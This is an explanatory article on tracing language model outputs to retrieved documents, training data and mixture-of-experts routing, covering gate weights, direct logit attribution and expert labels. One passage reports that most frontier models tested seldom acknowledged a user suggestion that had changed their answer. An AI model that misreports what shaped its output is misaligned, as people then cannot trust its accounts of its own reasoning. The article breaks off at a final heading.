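# Tracing language model outputs to experts, retrieved documents and training data

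## What an output can be traced to, and what each kind of link claims

A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Suppose someone types "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "Canberra". The answer comes most directly from a calculation over the model's parameters, billions of numbers set by training on a large body of text. That text very likely named Canberra many times. If the model runs inside a search product, its input may also have contained a web page about the city.

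*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu et al., 2025) sorts the possible origins of an output into the model, its internal structure, its training data and the external data it receives while answering. Identifying which model wrote a text is a detection problem with its own methods. Linking the Canberra answer to parameters, documents or training text requires some understanding of how a model computes and how it learned.

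### How a transformer answers and learns

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each one. This vector is the token's hidden state, and every layer revises it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the revision as a sum:

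hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ₋₁ is the hidden state that enters layer l, aₗ is what attention adds and fₗ is what the feed-forward layer adds. Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then uses those weights to combine information from their hidden states. The feed-forward layer transforms each token's hidden state separately.

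When a model processes the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the hidden state at the last position starts as a vector for the word "is". By the last layer, attention has added information from "capital" and "Australia", and the feed-forward layers have transformed the combined vector. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary against the final hidden state. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The model calculates these probabilities without looking up a sentence about Australia, and it will usually write "Canberra" if that word receives most of the probability.

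Training runs the same prediction on existing text, where the next token is known. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and an optimizer moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each update combines the gradients of many passages. A sentence about Canberra therefore slightly shifts a great many parameters, and later updates shift the same parameters again for other reasons. The sentence is not stored as a separate entry that someone could look up.

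Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied this process in OLMo, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions and its training data in order. They wrote passages about invented entities, among them a government of Mars, and inserted them into the training batches. The probability of the invented facts jumped after the model trained on a passage, then fell as training continued on other text. When they injected a passage ten times, 100 steps apart, the small gains added up. The probability peaked some steps after each exposure because the optimizer carries part of each gradient into later updates. The model presumably learned common facts, such as Canberra being the capital of Australia, in this way from thousands of pages, which makes it hard to attribute such a fact to any one page.

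### Selecting parameters and selecting documents

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer holds several parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small learned router scores them for each token. Only the highest-scoring few run, and the layer multiplies each one's output by a gate weight and adds the results. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer in which four of 128 experts run for a token. That is about 3% of the experts but a larger share of the model, since attention and other common parts run every time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the largest design the paper lists, selects 16 of 896 experts and uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, and Tao and colleagues note that useful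 specialization may not appear at all, so it would be a mistake to assume that a geography expert handled Canberra.

Retrieval augmentation uses a search program to rank an external collection of documents against the question and feed the best matches into the prediction, most often by placing their text in the model's input. Attention can draw on this text just as it draws on the question. Retrieval leaves the parameters unchanged, and an operator can edit the collection overnight. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) say that data shape a model's behavior in two ways, as training data, which determine the parameters, and as context at the time of answering.

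The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* by Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classifies both experts and retrieved documents as explicit memory, meaning storage with its own means of access, and leaves ordinary fixed weights out of its scope. The grouping is fair as far as selection goes, because a log can record which experts or documents the system picked. But while a retrieved page is already a text with an author and an address, tracing an expert to any text takes further work, because an expert is a block of numbers that all the tokens routed to it during training helped to set.

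### Support, reliance and training influence

Said of the Canberra answer, "this came from that page" can mean three separate things.

A text *supports* a statement if a reader can check the statement against it, whether or not the model used it. For example, an atlas supports the Canberra answer. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call this corroborative attribution and allow stricter and looser tests: the text may contain the output word for word, paraphrase it or logically imply it. Corroboration is a relation between two texts and doesn't depend on what the model would have output under other conditions, so the same sources would corroborate the same answer from another model. Checking it requires only the output, the question that gives the output its meaning, and the candidate text.

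An output *relies* on a document in its context if changing that document would change the output. The test is to delete or alter the document, keep the model's weights, the question and the rest of the input fixed, and run the model again. This requires the full context and the ability to rerun the model, but not necessarily access to its weights. Because models sample their words, they can give different answers to the same input. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, therefore draw four answers with the information withheld. They call the information influential if the original answer matches what the information pointed to and at most one of the four new answers does. By this rule, a page that says "Canberra" is not influential if at least two of the four answers drawn without it also say Canberra.

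The output alone cannot show whether a model relied on a source, and asking the model is a poor substitute for testing whether it did. Zhou and colleagues examined eleven frontier models, and nine of them credited a user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed the answer.

*Training influence* is how the output would differ if developers had trained the model without a given example or source. Worledge and colleagues call it contributive attribution, and they distinguish a change in the loss from a change in meaning. Suppose a model says the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometers. If the model trained without a given source would have said "3,475,000 meters", the meaning would be the same, but "At least 3,000 kilometers" would be a different answer.

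The direct test is to retrain the model, which is rarely affordable for a large one. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper version that starts from a saved checkpoint, edits the relevant documents in the next stretch of training data (for instance, so that "Paris" and "France" no longer occur together), repeats training on that stretch and compares the result with the model trained on the unedited data. This still requires the checkpoints, the optimizer's internal state and the training data in its original order. Gradient-based estimates avoid retraining but require the model's weights and the training text, and Wührl and colleagues point out that commercial services do not disclose their training data.

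A developer might remove a document from the training data, change its weight, or replace the whole data mixture, and an estimate of the effect of one action does not justify a conclusion about another. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses f for some measure of the model's behavior and θ for its trained parameters. The effect of removing a document z is f(θ₋z) − f(θ), where θ₋z are the parameters that training without z would have produced. The effect of reweighting z is the slope of f as z counts for slightly more than usual. The effect of replacing the mixture is found by comparing f under the two mixtures.

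### When only one claim holds

Suppose a model answers a question about Canberra without retrieval, and an encyclopedia article published after its training ended supports the answer. The model didn't use the article to produce the answer. Some citation systems create links to such sources by design. RARR, one of the systems Worledge and colleagues review, writes the answer first and then searches the web for passages that agree with it.

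A weaker model might answer "Sydney" without retrieval, but switch to "Canberra" when given a page, published last week, which says that Sydney is Australia's largest city but not its capital. The new answer relies on the page, even though the page can't be used to check it, because it never mentions Canberra, and was published too late to be in the training data. Zhou and colleagues would score this page as non-influential because their rule counts only information that points to the answer given, so reliance is broader than influence as they define it.

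Training influence can occur without support or reliance. Suppose a travel site in the training data repeats "Canberra, Australia" on hundreds of hotel listings but never says which city is the capital. If the model correctly names Canberra as the capital but would have answered Sydney without that site, the site influenced the answer without supporting it. With no retrieval, the model also has nothing in its context to rely on.

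In real models too, the sentences that state a fact may not be the ones that most influence the answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared BM25, a keyword search that ignores the model, with a gradient-based method called TrackStar. BM25 was better at finding sentences that state a fact. But one extra training step on a sentence chosen by TrackStar raised the probability of the right answer by 0.90 percentage points on average, compared with 0.41 for BM25 and 0.52 for sentences already annotated as stating the fact. For the prompt that asks where the Munich Symphony Orchestra originated, TrackStar's top training passage was a note on a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. These figures are only indirect evidence of training influence, because they measure the effect of an extra step at the end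 of training rather than of leaving a sentence out from the start. Still, they make it hard to treat a sentence that supports an answer as its likely cause. As the models grew, the passages that most influenced an answer more often stated the fact, but not always.

Reliance and training influence also depend on how much is removed. If two retrieved pages both name Canberra, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged, while deleting both changes it. Such duplicates are common. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines 48 questions about long documents in which a second page repeats the needed fact, and a search for only five pages returned both copies for about half of the questions. *Jevidence* (2026) distinguishes four cases: a single passage changes the answer, only all the marked passages together change it, unmarked passages also carry the evidence, or the model does not need the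 document. A question as easy as naming Australia's capital would often fall into the last group.

Training data repeat facts on a far larger scale. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Marie Curie's birth in Warsaw, which dozens of differently worded articles may state. Removing one article about Canberra would probably not change the answer, but that does not mean the articles as a group had no effect. A claim of reliance or influence is therefore incomplete without a specified unit, whether a sentence, a document or an entire source.

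### Which parameters were active

A log of the router's choices supports a weaker claim, that a given set of parameters was active while the model produced "Canberra". Getting this evidence requires access to the running model or a log from its operator. The log doesn't show whether the answer depended on those parameters, because an expert can run without contributing anything the answer needed. Testing that requires an ablation, which means switching the expert off and checking whether the output changes. Even if it does, the result would tie the answer to a component without showing which texts shaped it.

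Identifying which parameters ran does not narrow the calculation for a dense model, since every parameter is active for every token. For Kimi K3, it narrows the calculation for each token to under 4% of the parameters, which is still 104 billion. Each token of the question and answer gets its own selection, so the whole exchange uses a larger set.

### Matching the question to the claim

People have different reasons for asking where an output came from. Readers want to check the output and avoid plagiarism. Writers may want credit, which requires tracing particular outputs, or payment, which Wührl and colleagues think a blanket license could sometimes provide without tracing. For suspected memorization, Worledge and colleagues propose requiring both an exact match and high influence. Licensing disputes also require separating influence from permission because, as Matlin and colleagues stress,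 showing a work's contribution never confers a right to train on it.

| Question | Claim that answers it | What it takes to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reader verify this answer? | Support | The output and a text to check it against |
| The answer is wrong. Did a retrieved page cause the error? | Reliance | The full context, and reruns with the page removed or corrected |
| The answer is wrong without retrieval. Which training text lies behind it? | Training influence | Weights and training data; retraining to confirm |
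| Did the model copy this passage from a particular book? | Word-for-word support, together with reliance (book in the context) or training influence (book in the training data) | The book, plus the access that the second claim needs |
| Do a publisher's works contribute to the model's answers, as a licensing claim alleges? | Training influence of the whole collection; reliance for works retrieved at the time | Training records and retraining; logs of retrieved pages and reruns |
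| What changes if the operator removes a source? | Reliance for a source in the search collection; training influence for one in the training data | Reruns without the source; retraining without it |
| Which experts ran for this question? | Only that those parameters were active | A log of the router's choices |

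## Recording which experts process an input

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router does a short calculation for every token to choose which experts process it, and a log records those choices. Models differ in the details of this calculation, so the same log entry can mean different things from one model to another.

### From router logits to a weighted sum

The router holds one vector of learned numbers for each expert. When a token's hidden state h arrives, the router takes the dot product of h with each expert's vector, zᵢ = wᵢ · h. This raw score is the expert's logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

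pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities (top-k selection) and computes the weighted sum of their outputs:

f = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), over the k selected experts

Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, gᵢ is its gate weight, and f is the layer's feed-forward term. Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2:

| Expert | Logit | Probability | Runs | Gate weight after rescaling |
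|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.61 | yes | 0.73 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.22 | yes | 0.27 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.14 | no | none |
| D | −1.0 | 0.03 | no | none |

Rescaling divides the two surviving probabilities by their sum, 0.83, so that the gate weights add up to 1. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the gate this way. OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, skips this step and multiplies each expert's output by its original probability, so A and B would get 0.61 and 0.22 (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, *OLMoE*, 2024). Other models replace softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each logit to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. With rescaling, A and B would then get 0.55 and 0.45. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses the square root of a softplus in the models that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026)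 describes. All these functions keep the logits in the same order, so A and B always run, but B's gate weight can range from 0.22 to 0.45. Gate weights from two different models are therefore not on a common scale.

The router chooses experts based on the hidden state, which depends on the surrounding text as well as the word. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, gave a small model the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank". The two sets of experts overlapped by only 14% at the first routing step. Their router compares directions (cosine similarity) instead of taking a plain dot product, but context also affects which experts ordinary routers choose. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, found that in the first layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, "apple" used much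 the same experts in an everyday text and a programming text. The overlap was smaller in later layers.

They also show that similar hidden states must get similar logits, because the router is a linear map. But quite different hidden states can be sent to the same experts, because the router reduces a hidden state of thousands of numbers to a few dozen or a few hundred scores. Two matching log entries are therefore weak evidence that the model was doing the same thing both times.

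### Design choices that change what a record means

**Load balancing.** Without a countermeasure, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model that way, its first layer initially sent every token to a single expert. Another expert later picked up some of the tokens, and the rest stayed almost unused. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss:

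L = N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. If each token goes to one expert, the penalty L is 1 when the load is even and N when a single expert receives every token with probability 1. OLMoE's training loss gives L a weight of 0.01.

The penalty pushes the router to spread tokens across experts whether or not the tokens differ meaningfully. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that this limits specialization. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick derive, for a simplified version of the loss, that the penalty makes the router ignore what the hidden states have in common. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b but not in models whose developers balanced the load without the penalty. Two tokens may therefore share much that their routing does not reflect.

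*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced the alternative. During training, a controller raises a bias for each underused expert and lowers it for each overused one. The layer adds the bias to the scores when it selects experts, but it computes the gate weights from the scores without the bias, as *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) stresses. Suppose expert C in the example has a bias of 0.8 and the others have none. Its score for selection is 1.3, which beats B's 1.0, so A and C run, with rescaled gate weights of 0.82 and 0.18. The log lists C, although the router gave B a higher score before the bias was added. DeepSeek-V4 uses this method, plus a slight penalty on imbalance within a single sequence, which presumably makes a text on one subject less likely to use only a few experts.

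**Shared experts.** Some models add experts that run for every token. The model adds their outputs to those of the routed experts without a gate weight from the router. Shared experts are meant to learn what all texts need, so that the routed experts can learn the rest. The specification page *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists one shared expert and 384 routed experts, of which six run per token. A log of the router's choices omits the shared expert, even though an answer may depend heavily on it. OLMoE has no shared expert because Muennighoff and colleagues found that one made their test model slightly worse. According to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B also has none and selects eight of 128 experts.

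**Experts choosing tokens.** In the designs so far, each token gets a fixed number of experts. In an expert-choice layer, each expert instead takes a fixed number of tokens from the sequence, the ones that score highest for it, so the load is always even. But a token may get several experts or none, and whether an expert takes it depends on how other tokens score. The same word with the same logits could therefore have different entries in two texts. Selection also depends on later tokens, which don't exist yet when a model is writing an answer, so the method is awkward for text generation. In Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison, expert choice trained about 20% faster but did worse on every task they plotted. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes token choice, where each token selects its experts, as the dominant setting in the literature.

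**Routing by a fixed hash.** *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021) proposed replacing the learned choice of experts with a fixed rule that assigns every token in the vocabulary to its experts. DeepSeek-V4 does this in its earliest layers, the first three in the Pro version. NVIDIA's *nemo automodel.components.models.deepseek v4.model*, a documentation page for code that runs these models, describes a lookup table from token to experts. The layer still computes the gate weights. In these layers, the token "bank" gets the same experts in a text about a river as in a financial report, and anyone with the table could list the experts without running the model. The list of experts for these layers therefore carries no information about context, and comparisons between texts should leave it out.

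### What to log, and in which models

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) call the mixture of experts the dominant choice for scaling up large language models. In 2024, Muennighoff and colleagues listed Google's Gemini 1.5 and, reportedly, OpenAI's GPT-4 as examples. Outsiders can't log the routing in closed models like these, so they have to trust the operator's log.

Anyone with the hardware can attach recording code to each layer of an open-weights model. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) instrumented all 43 layers of the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash to study how information moves between layers. On a smaller scale, *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examined OLMoE's routing on 80 prompts, with 32 tokens generated for each.

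A usable record has a row for each token at each layer, listing the token, its position, the selected experts and their gate weights. OLMoE has 16 layers and selects eight experts in each, so each token has 128 expert entries, and the generated tokens of those 80 prompts have about 328,000. The record should also name the exact version of the model and, if a bias affects which experts are selected, include the scores without the bias.

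The experts that directly helped to score a token are in the rows for the position before it. For the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the model predicts "Canberra" at the position of "is", so the rows for "is" contain the experts that directly helped to score "Canberra". The rows for "Canberra" contain the experts that helped to score the token after it. Experts at positions before "is" also contribute to the prediction of "Canberra", because attention carries their results forward.

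Routing logs can be sensitive. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite security research that found that patterns of expert use can leak information about what a user asked.

### Why a gate weight is not a contribution

A selected expert may contribute almost nothing, because its output can be a vector near zero, as Herbst and colleagues note. An expert computes a set of intermediate numbers, called neurons (1,024 of them in OLMoE), multiplies each by a learned output vector, and adds up the results. If the neurons that matter for a token are close to zero, the output is too, and the expert contributes little whatever its gate weight.

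Suppose each hidden state in the four-expert example has two numbers, and that expert A outputs (0.1, 0) and expert B outputs (4, −2). Multiplying these outputs by the gate weights, 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B, gives contributions of about (0.07, 0) and (1.08, −0.54). B's contribution is about 16 times as long as A's, even though A's gate weight is nearly three times B's.

The length of the weighted output, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(h)‖, is a better measure of an expert's contribution than the gate weight, and Herbst and colleagues use it to find the passages in which an expert is most active. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to single neurons by multiplying the gate weight, the activation and the length of the neuron's output vector. But length does not show which word a contribution favors.

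Direct logit attribution measures that. The model's score for a token t is the dot product of the final hidden state, after normalization, with a learned vector uₜ. The final hidden state is a sum of everything the layers added, so the score can be split into one part per component. The part that belongs to expert i is roughly

Aᵢ→ₜ ≈ LNₗᵢₙ(gᵢ Eᵢ(h)) · uₜ

where LNₗᵢₙ is a linear stand-in for the normalization. Leave the normalization aside for a moment, and suppose that u is (0.5, 1) for "Canberra" and (1, 0) for "Sydney". Expert B then adds 0.5 × 1.08 − 0.54 = 0 to the score of "Canberra" and 1.08 to that of "Sydney". The expert with by far the larger contribution is pushing toward the wrong city, which neither its gate weight nor its length would reveal.

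The final normalization divides the hidden state by a measure of its size, which depends on all the contributions together. Removing one contribution would change the divisor and with it the effect of the others, so no exact split exists. Direct logit attribution therefore replaces the normalization with its first-order approximation around the hidden state the model reached. The contributions then roughly add up and can be compared. The approximation should be good for a component that is small relative to the total and worse for one that dominates it.

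Even a perfect split would cover only the direct effect. An expert in layer 3 may add nothing directly to the score of "Canberra" but still change what attention picks up in layer 10 or which later experts run. Measuring these indirect effects requires intervening on the expert and rerunning the later layers. Raising every token's score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparing an expert's effect on two candidate answers is safer than looking at its effect on one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, avoid the problem of uniform score shifts by measuring how much the log-probability of the right token rises when they add a neuron's gate-weighted output to the hidden state.

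Herbst and colleagues used direct logit attribution to check descriptions that a language model had written for 30 experts in OLMoE. They used each description to generate sentences containing a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", "the" is the trigger and "room" the target. The expert was usually either the top contributor to the target word in its layer or among the top eight. The router did not select the expert in 80% of cases on sentences written for other experts. Ranking in the top eight is fairly weak evidence, because only eight experts run per token in OLMoE and the other 56 contribute nothing, so a selected expert could rank there merely by not lowering the target word's score.

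DeepSeek-V4 adds a complication of its own. It carries four parallel streams between layers where an ordinary transformer carries one hidden state, and each layer mixes them:

Xₗ₊₁ = Bₗ Xₗ + Cₗ Fₗ(Aₗ Xₗ)

Aₗ combines the streams into an ordinary input for layer l, Cₗ spreads the layer's output Fₗ back over them, and Bₗ mixes the streams' existing contents. An expert's output passes through the B matrix of every later layer, so an attribution has to account for those matrices. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* found that the mixing stays close to the identity, so accounting for it may change the attribution little in practice.

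### From active experts to training data

During training, a token produces gradients only for the experts that processed it. In principle, the experts recorded in a log can therefore be traced to the subset of training text that shaped them, but that subset is enormous.

OLMoE has 64 experts per layer, uses eight per token and trained on about 5 trillion tokens. If the load was even, each expert learned from

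5 trillion × 8/64 = 625 billion tokens

This is about 170 times the size of the English Wikipedia and Wikibooks portion of its training data. The model used attention and its embeddings, the vectors it looks up for input tokens, on all 5 trillion tokens. Sparser routing doesn't reduce the amount of text per expert much, because sparser models tend to train on more text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs six of 384 routed experts for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 516 billion per expert under even load. That figure excludes a later stage in which DeepSeek trained separate models for mathematics, coding and other domains and distilled them into one. DeepSeek calls those models experts too, but they are whole models, so a routing log doesn't record them.

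In practice, some experts process more tokens than others. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) warns that rarely used experts may get too little gradient signal to learn well. Muennighoff and colleagues found fairly balanced routing in OLMoE on general web text, but some experts ran far more or less often than chance on scientific papers. Still, an OLMoE expert that received a tenth of the even share during training would have learned from more than 60 billion tokens.

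Training an expert on a subset of tokens does not limit it to a subset of documents. OLMoE's training documents average about 1,300 tokens, and the router assigns each token to an eighth of the experts in every layer. If it assigned tokens independently, the probability that a given expert would miss all of a 100-token passage would be (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about two in a million. The true probability is higher because tokens from one document resemble each other, but most documents of ordinary length probably still reached most experts. Each training step processed about 4.2 million tokens, so a typical expert combined gradients from about 500,000 of them in a single update.

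The finished model's router also does not reliably show which experts processed a document during training. After 1% of OLMoE's training, at most about 60% of expert selections matched those of the finished model, and after 40%, at most about 80% did. OLMoE's developers released versions saved every 5,000 steps, so a researcher can run a document through the version saved closest to when the model trained on it, which few other models allow.

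An expert path, the sequence of experts across all layers, looks far more specific than a single expert. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a model with 24 layers of 16 experts has about 10²⁹ possible paths, even counting only the top expert in each layer. Large training runs use far fewer tokens, around 10¹³. OLMoE's 16 layers of 64 experts give the same number of paths, and counting all eight selected experts in each layer raises the number to about 10¹⁵⁴.

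Gu and colleagues emphasize that tokens cluster in a small fraction of these paths, with some paths handling mostly punctuation and others mostly names. There can still be many rare paths. In a conventional model, they measured an entropy of 22.20 bits for the paths of about 7 million tokens, close to the roughly 22.7 bits expected if every token had taken a different path. This suggests that most tokens in the sample shared their path with few or no others.

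However, a rare path does not point to rare training text. Suppose a model has two layers, and a token in a user's question goes through expert 3 and then expert 7. In training, recipes went through 3 and then 2, and court rulings went through 5 and then 7. No training token took the path 3–7, yet expert 3 was thoroughly trained on recipes and expert 7 on court rulings. In OLMoE, if tokens were spread evenly across experts, each expert on even the rarest path was trained on 625 billion tokens, nearly all of which took other paths. A developer could identify the data source from the routing only by giving each expert its own source from the start.

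Common paths are no more selective. Gu and colleagues tested a variant of their model in which neighboring layers share a router, and it performed about as well when restricted to its 500 most frequent paths. It trained on 100 billion tokens, so each of those paths would have carried around 200 million on average.

Training tokens that took the same path as the answer updated the same experts, so they may be a sensible place to start looking for influential text. But routing can't rule out other documents, because even one whose tokens never reached any expert on the path still changed the attention layers and embeddings. Those changes altered the hidden states that reach the experts, so training without that document could have produced a different answer.

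## Working out what an expert responds to

A routing log might show that expert 17 in layer 15 ran while a model was writing a formula, but the number is only an index. Interpreting the expert means finding out what kinds of text the router sends to it and what it contributes when it runs.

Early studies tried to work out what an expert responds to by counting how many of its tokens came from each of several sources, such as scientific papers and computer code. The developers of Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, did this in 2024 and saw no obvious pattern by topic. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) repeated the count on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. A few experts received far more than their share of code or scientific papers, but most received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to its size. Such sources may be the wrong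 categories, so newer work starts from the individual tokens on which an expert is active.

### From active tokens to a tested description

Researchers collect text on which the expert is active, have a language model propose a description, and test whether the description predicts where the expert is active in text not used in the first step. Herbst and colleagues did this for hundreds of experts in OLMoE, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B.

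They drew two million tokens of text from a large public collection, in 32-token snippets. For each expert, they scored every snippet by the longest gate-weighted output vector that the expert produced on any of its tokens, and kept the 40 highest-scoring snippets. A language model read 20 of these, along with the three words that the expert promoted most where its output peaked, and wrote a one-sentence label. A language-model scorer then received 10 of the remaining snippets, mixed with 10 on which other experts in the layer were active, and judged which ones fit the label.

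The result is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the scorer's picks that were right) with recall (the share of the right snippets that it picked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Most experts scored above 0.8. One exception was an OLMoE expert in layer 11, which got a label about completing common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 snippets. But the expert also continued "j" to "jungle" and completed file paths and web addresses. Using this label, the scorer picked only correct snippets but found just 30% of them, for an F1 of 0.46.

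The high scores show only how well a label fits an expert's strongest activity. Two million tokens make about 62,500 snippets, and the 40 used both to write the label and to test it were the top 0.06%. An OLMoE expert with an average load would run on 250,000 of the two million tokens, so most of its activity was not tested. A scorer that accepted every snippet would also have reached 0.67, because half of the test snippets were right.

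Herbst and colleagues picked ten OLMoE experts at random from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 for the trigger-and-target test described earlier. A language model wrote 20 sentences for each expert, and the researchers checked them by hand. The router consistently selected each expert on the sentences written for it.

On control sentences, the router did not select the expert 80% of the time. This means little by itself, because OLMoE would not select an expert with an average load on 87.5% of tokens anyway. The contrast with the matched sentences indicates that these experts respond to what their labels describe, though they may respond to other things as well.

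### Experts as narrow operations

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts handle fine-grained tasks rather than broad subjects. An OLMoE expert in layer 15 is active inside LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, and makes closing brackets more likely. Another, in layer 1, continues chemical names after endings such as "-amine". Some experts do have a subject, but it is often very narrow. A Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran, and an OLMoE expert completes rules for role-playing games, turning "DR" into "Damage Reduction".

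For a measure that doesn't depend on written labels, Herbst and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into clusters, from 10 broad ones to 5,000 narrow ones. They then compared the mix of words each expert promoted with the average mix for its layer. In late layers, the experts differed from the average far more with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which the researchers read as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. Part of that gap probably comes from the measure itself, since merging narrow clusters into broad ones can reduce the measured difference but can't increase it.

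Herbst and colleagues also examined the neurons inside experts using sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from only the k neurons whose average activity differs most between tokens with and without the concept. If k = 1 is enough, a single neuron tracks the concept. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, such as "noun", "denominator of a LaTeX fraction" and "Boolean value in code". In the mixture-of-experts models, one neuron often did nearly as well as 64, while dense models usually needed more than one. Single neurons tracked concepts most clearly in the models that select the smallest fraction of their experts. OLMoE beat OLMo-7B, a dense relative that uses about seven times as many parameters per token.

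The comparison favors experts in two ways. It uses the best result from anywhere in each model, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, while OLMo-7B has 32 feed-forward layers. It also tests each expert only on tokens that the router sent there, so the router has already done part of the sorting. Even if the advantage is real, it applies to individual neurons, and an expert whose neurons each have a clear meaning could still serve many unrelated purposes.

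### Routing follows the hidden states

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick locate the source of specialization outside the experts. Because the router is a linear map, any regularity in its choices must come from the way the model arranges its hidden states. They prove a bound that makes this precise. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the router's vectors wᵢ, and let h and h′ be the hidden states of two tokens. Then

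‖Wh − Wh′‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(h − h′)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(h − h′)‖

Π keeps only the few main directions, in which hidden states vary most, and I − Π keeps the rest. The left side is the distance between the two tokens' logits. The first term on the right is the distance between the hidden states along the main directions, multiplied by the most the router can stretch a vector there. The last term is the contribution of the other directions, which is small if most of the variation lies in the main ones. The proof splits h − h′ into these two parts and applies the triangle inequality.

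In the four-expert example, experts A, B, C and D had logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and A and B ran. Suppose another token's hidden state differs by 0.1 along the main directions, the router stretches differences by a factor of at most 1.5, and the last term is 0.05. Then no logit can change by more than 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.2. Expert B stays at 0.8 or above and expert C at 0.7 or below, so A and B run for the second token too. If B and C had been nearly tied, the same difference could have made C run instead of B.

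Labels can still be meaningful despite the bound. If the hidden states of patent texts lie close together, the router will tend to send them to the same experts, and "patent text" may accurately describe one of them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found such a pattern at a coarse level, where mathematical and general web texts had different hidden states and used different experts. But explaining why an expert has its label requires explaining why the model gives those texts similar hidden states, which is an unsolved problem for dense models as well.

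At a finer level, the patterns were harder to interpret. The researchers ran 60 models' solutions to 30 mathematics competition questions through three mixture-of-experts models and noted which experts handled 80% of the load for each text. Their overlap score divides the number of experts that two texts share by the number that either one uses, so two sets of 20 experts with 15 in common overlap by 60%. The overlap was about 60% both for solutions to the same question written by different models and for solutions to different questions written by the same model. It was considerably higher for solutions to the same question written by the same model.

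This suggests that who wrote a solution affects the routing about as much as which problem it solves. It is weaker evidence against specialization by subject, because all 30 questions were mathematical and an expert for mathematics could have been active throughout.

A label that describes what an expert does when a model reads may not describe what it does when the model writes. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly the same experts while the model read them. Once the model began to answer the exam question, its use of experts moved away from that pattern. In another model, pairs of prompts with almost identical routing led to answers whose routing was sometimes similar and sometimes very different. Herbst and colleagues derived their labels from existing text, so those labels describe what experts do when a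 model reads.

### Several unrelated topics in one expert

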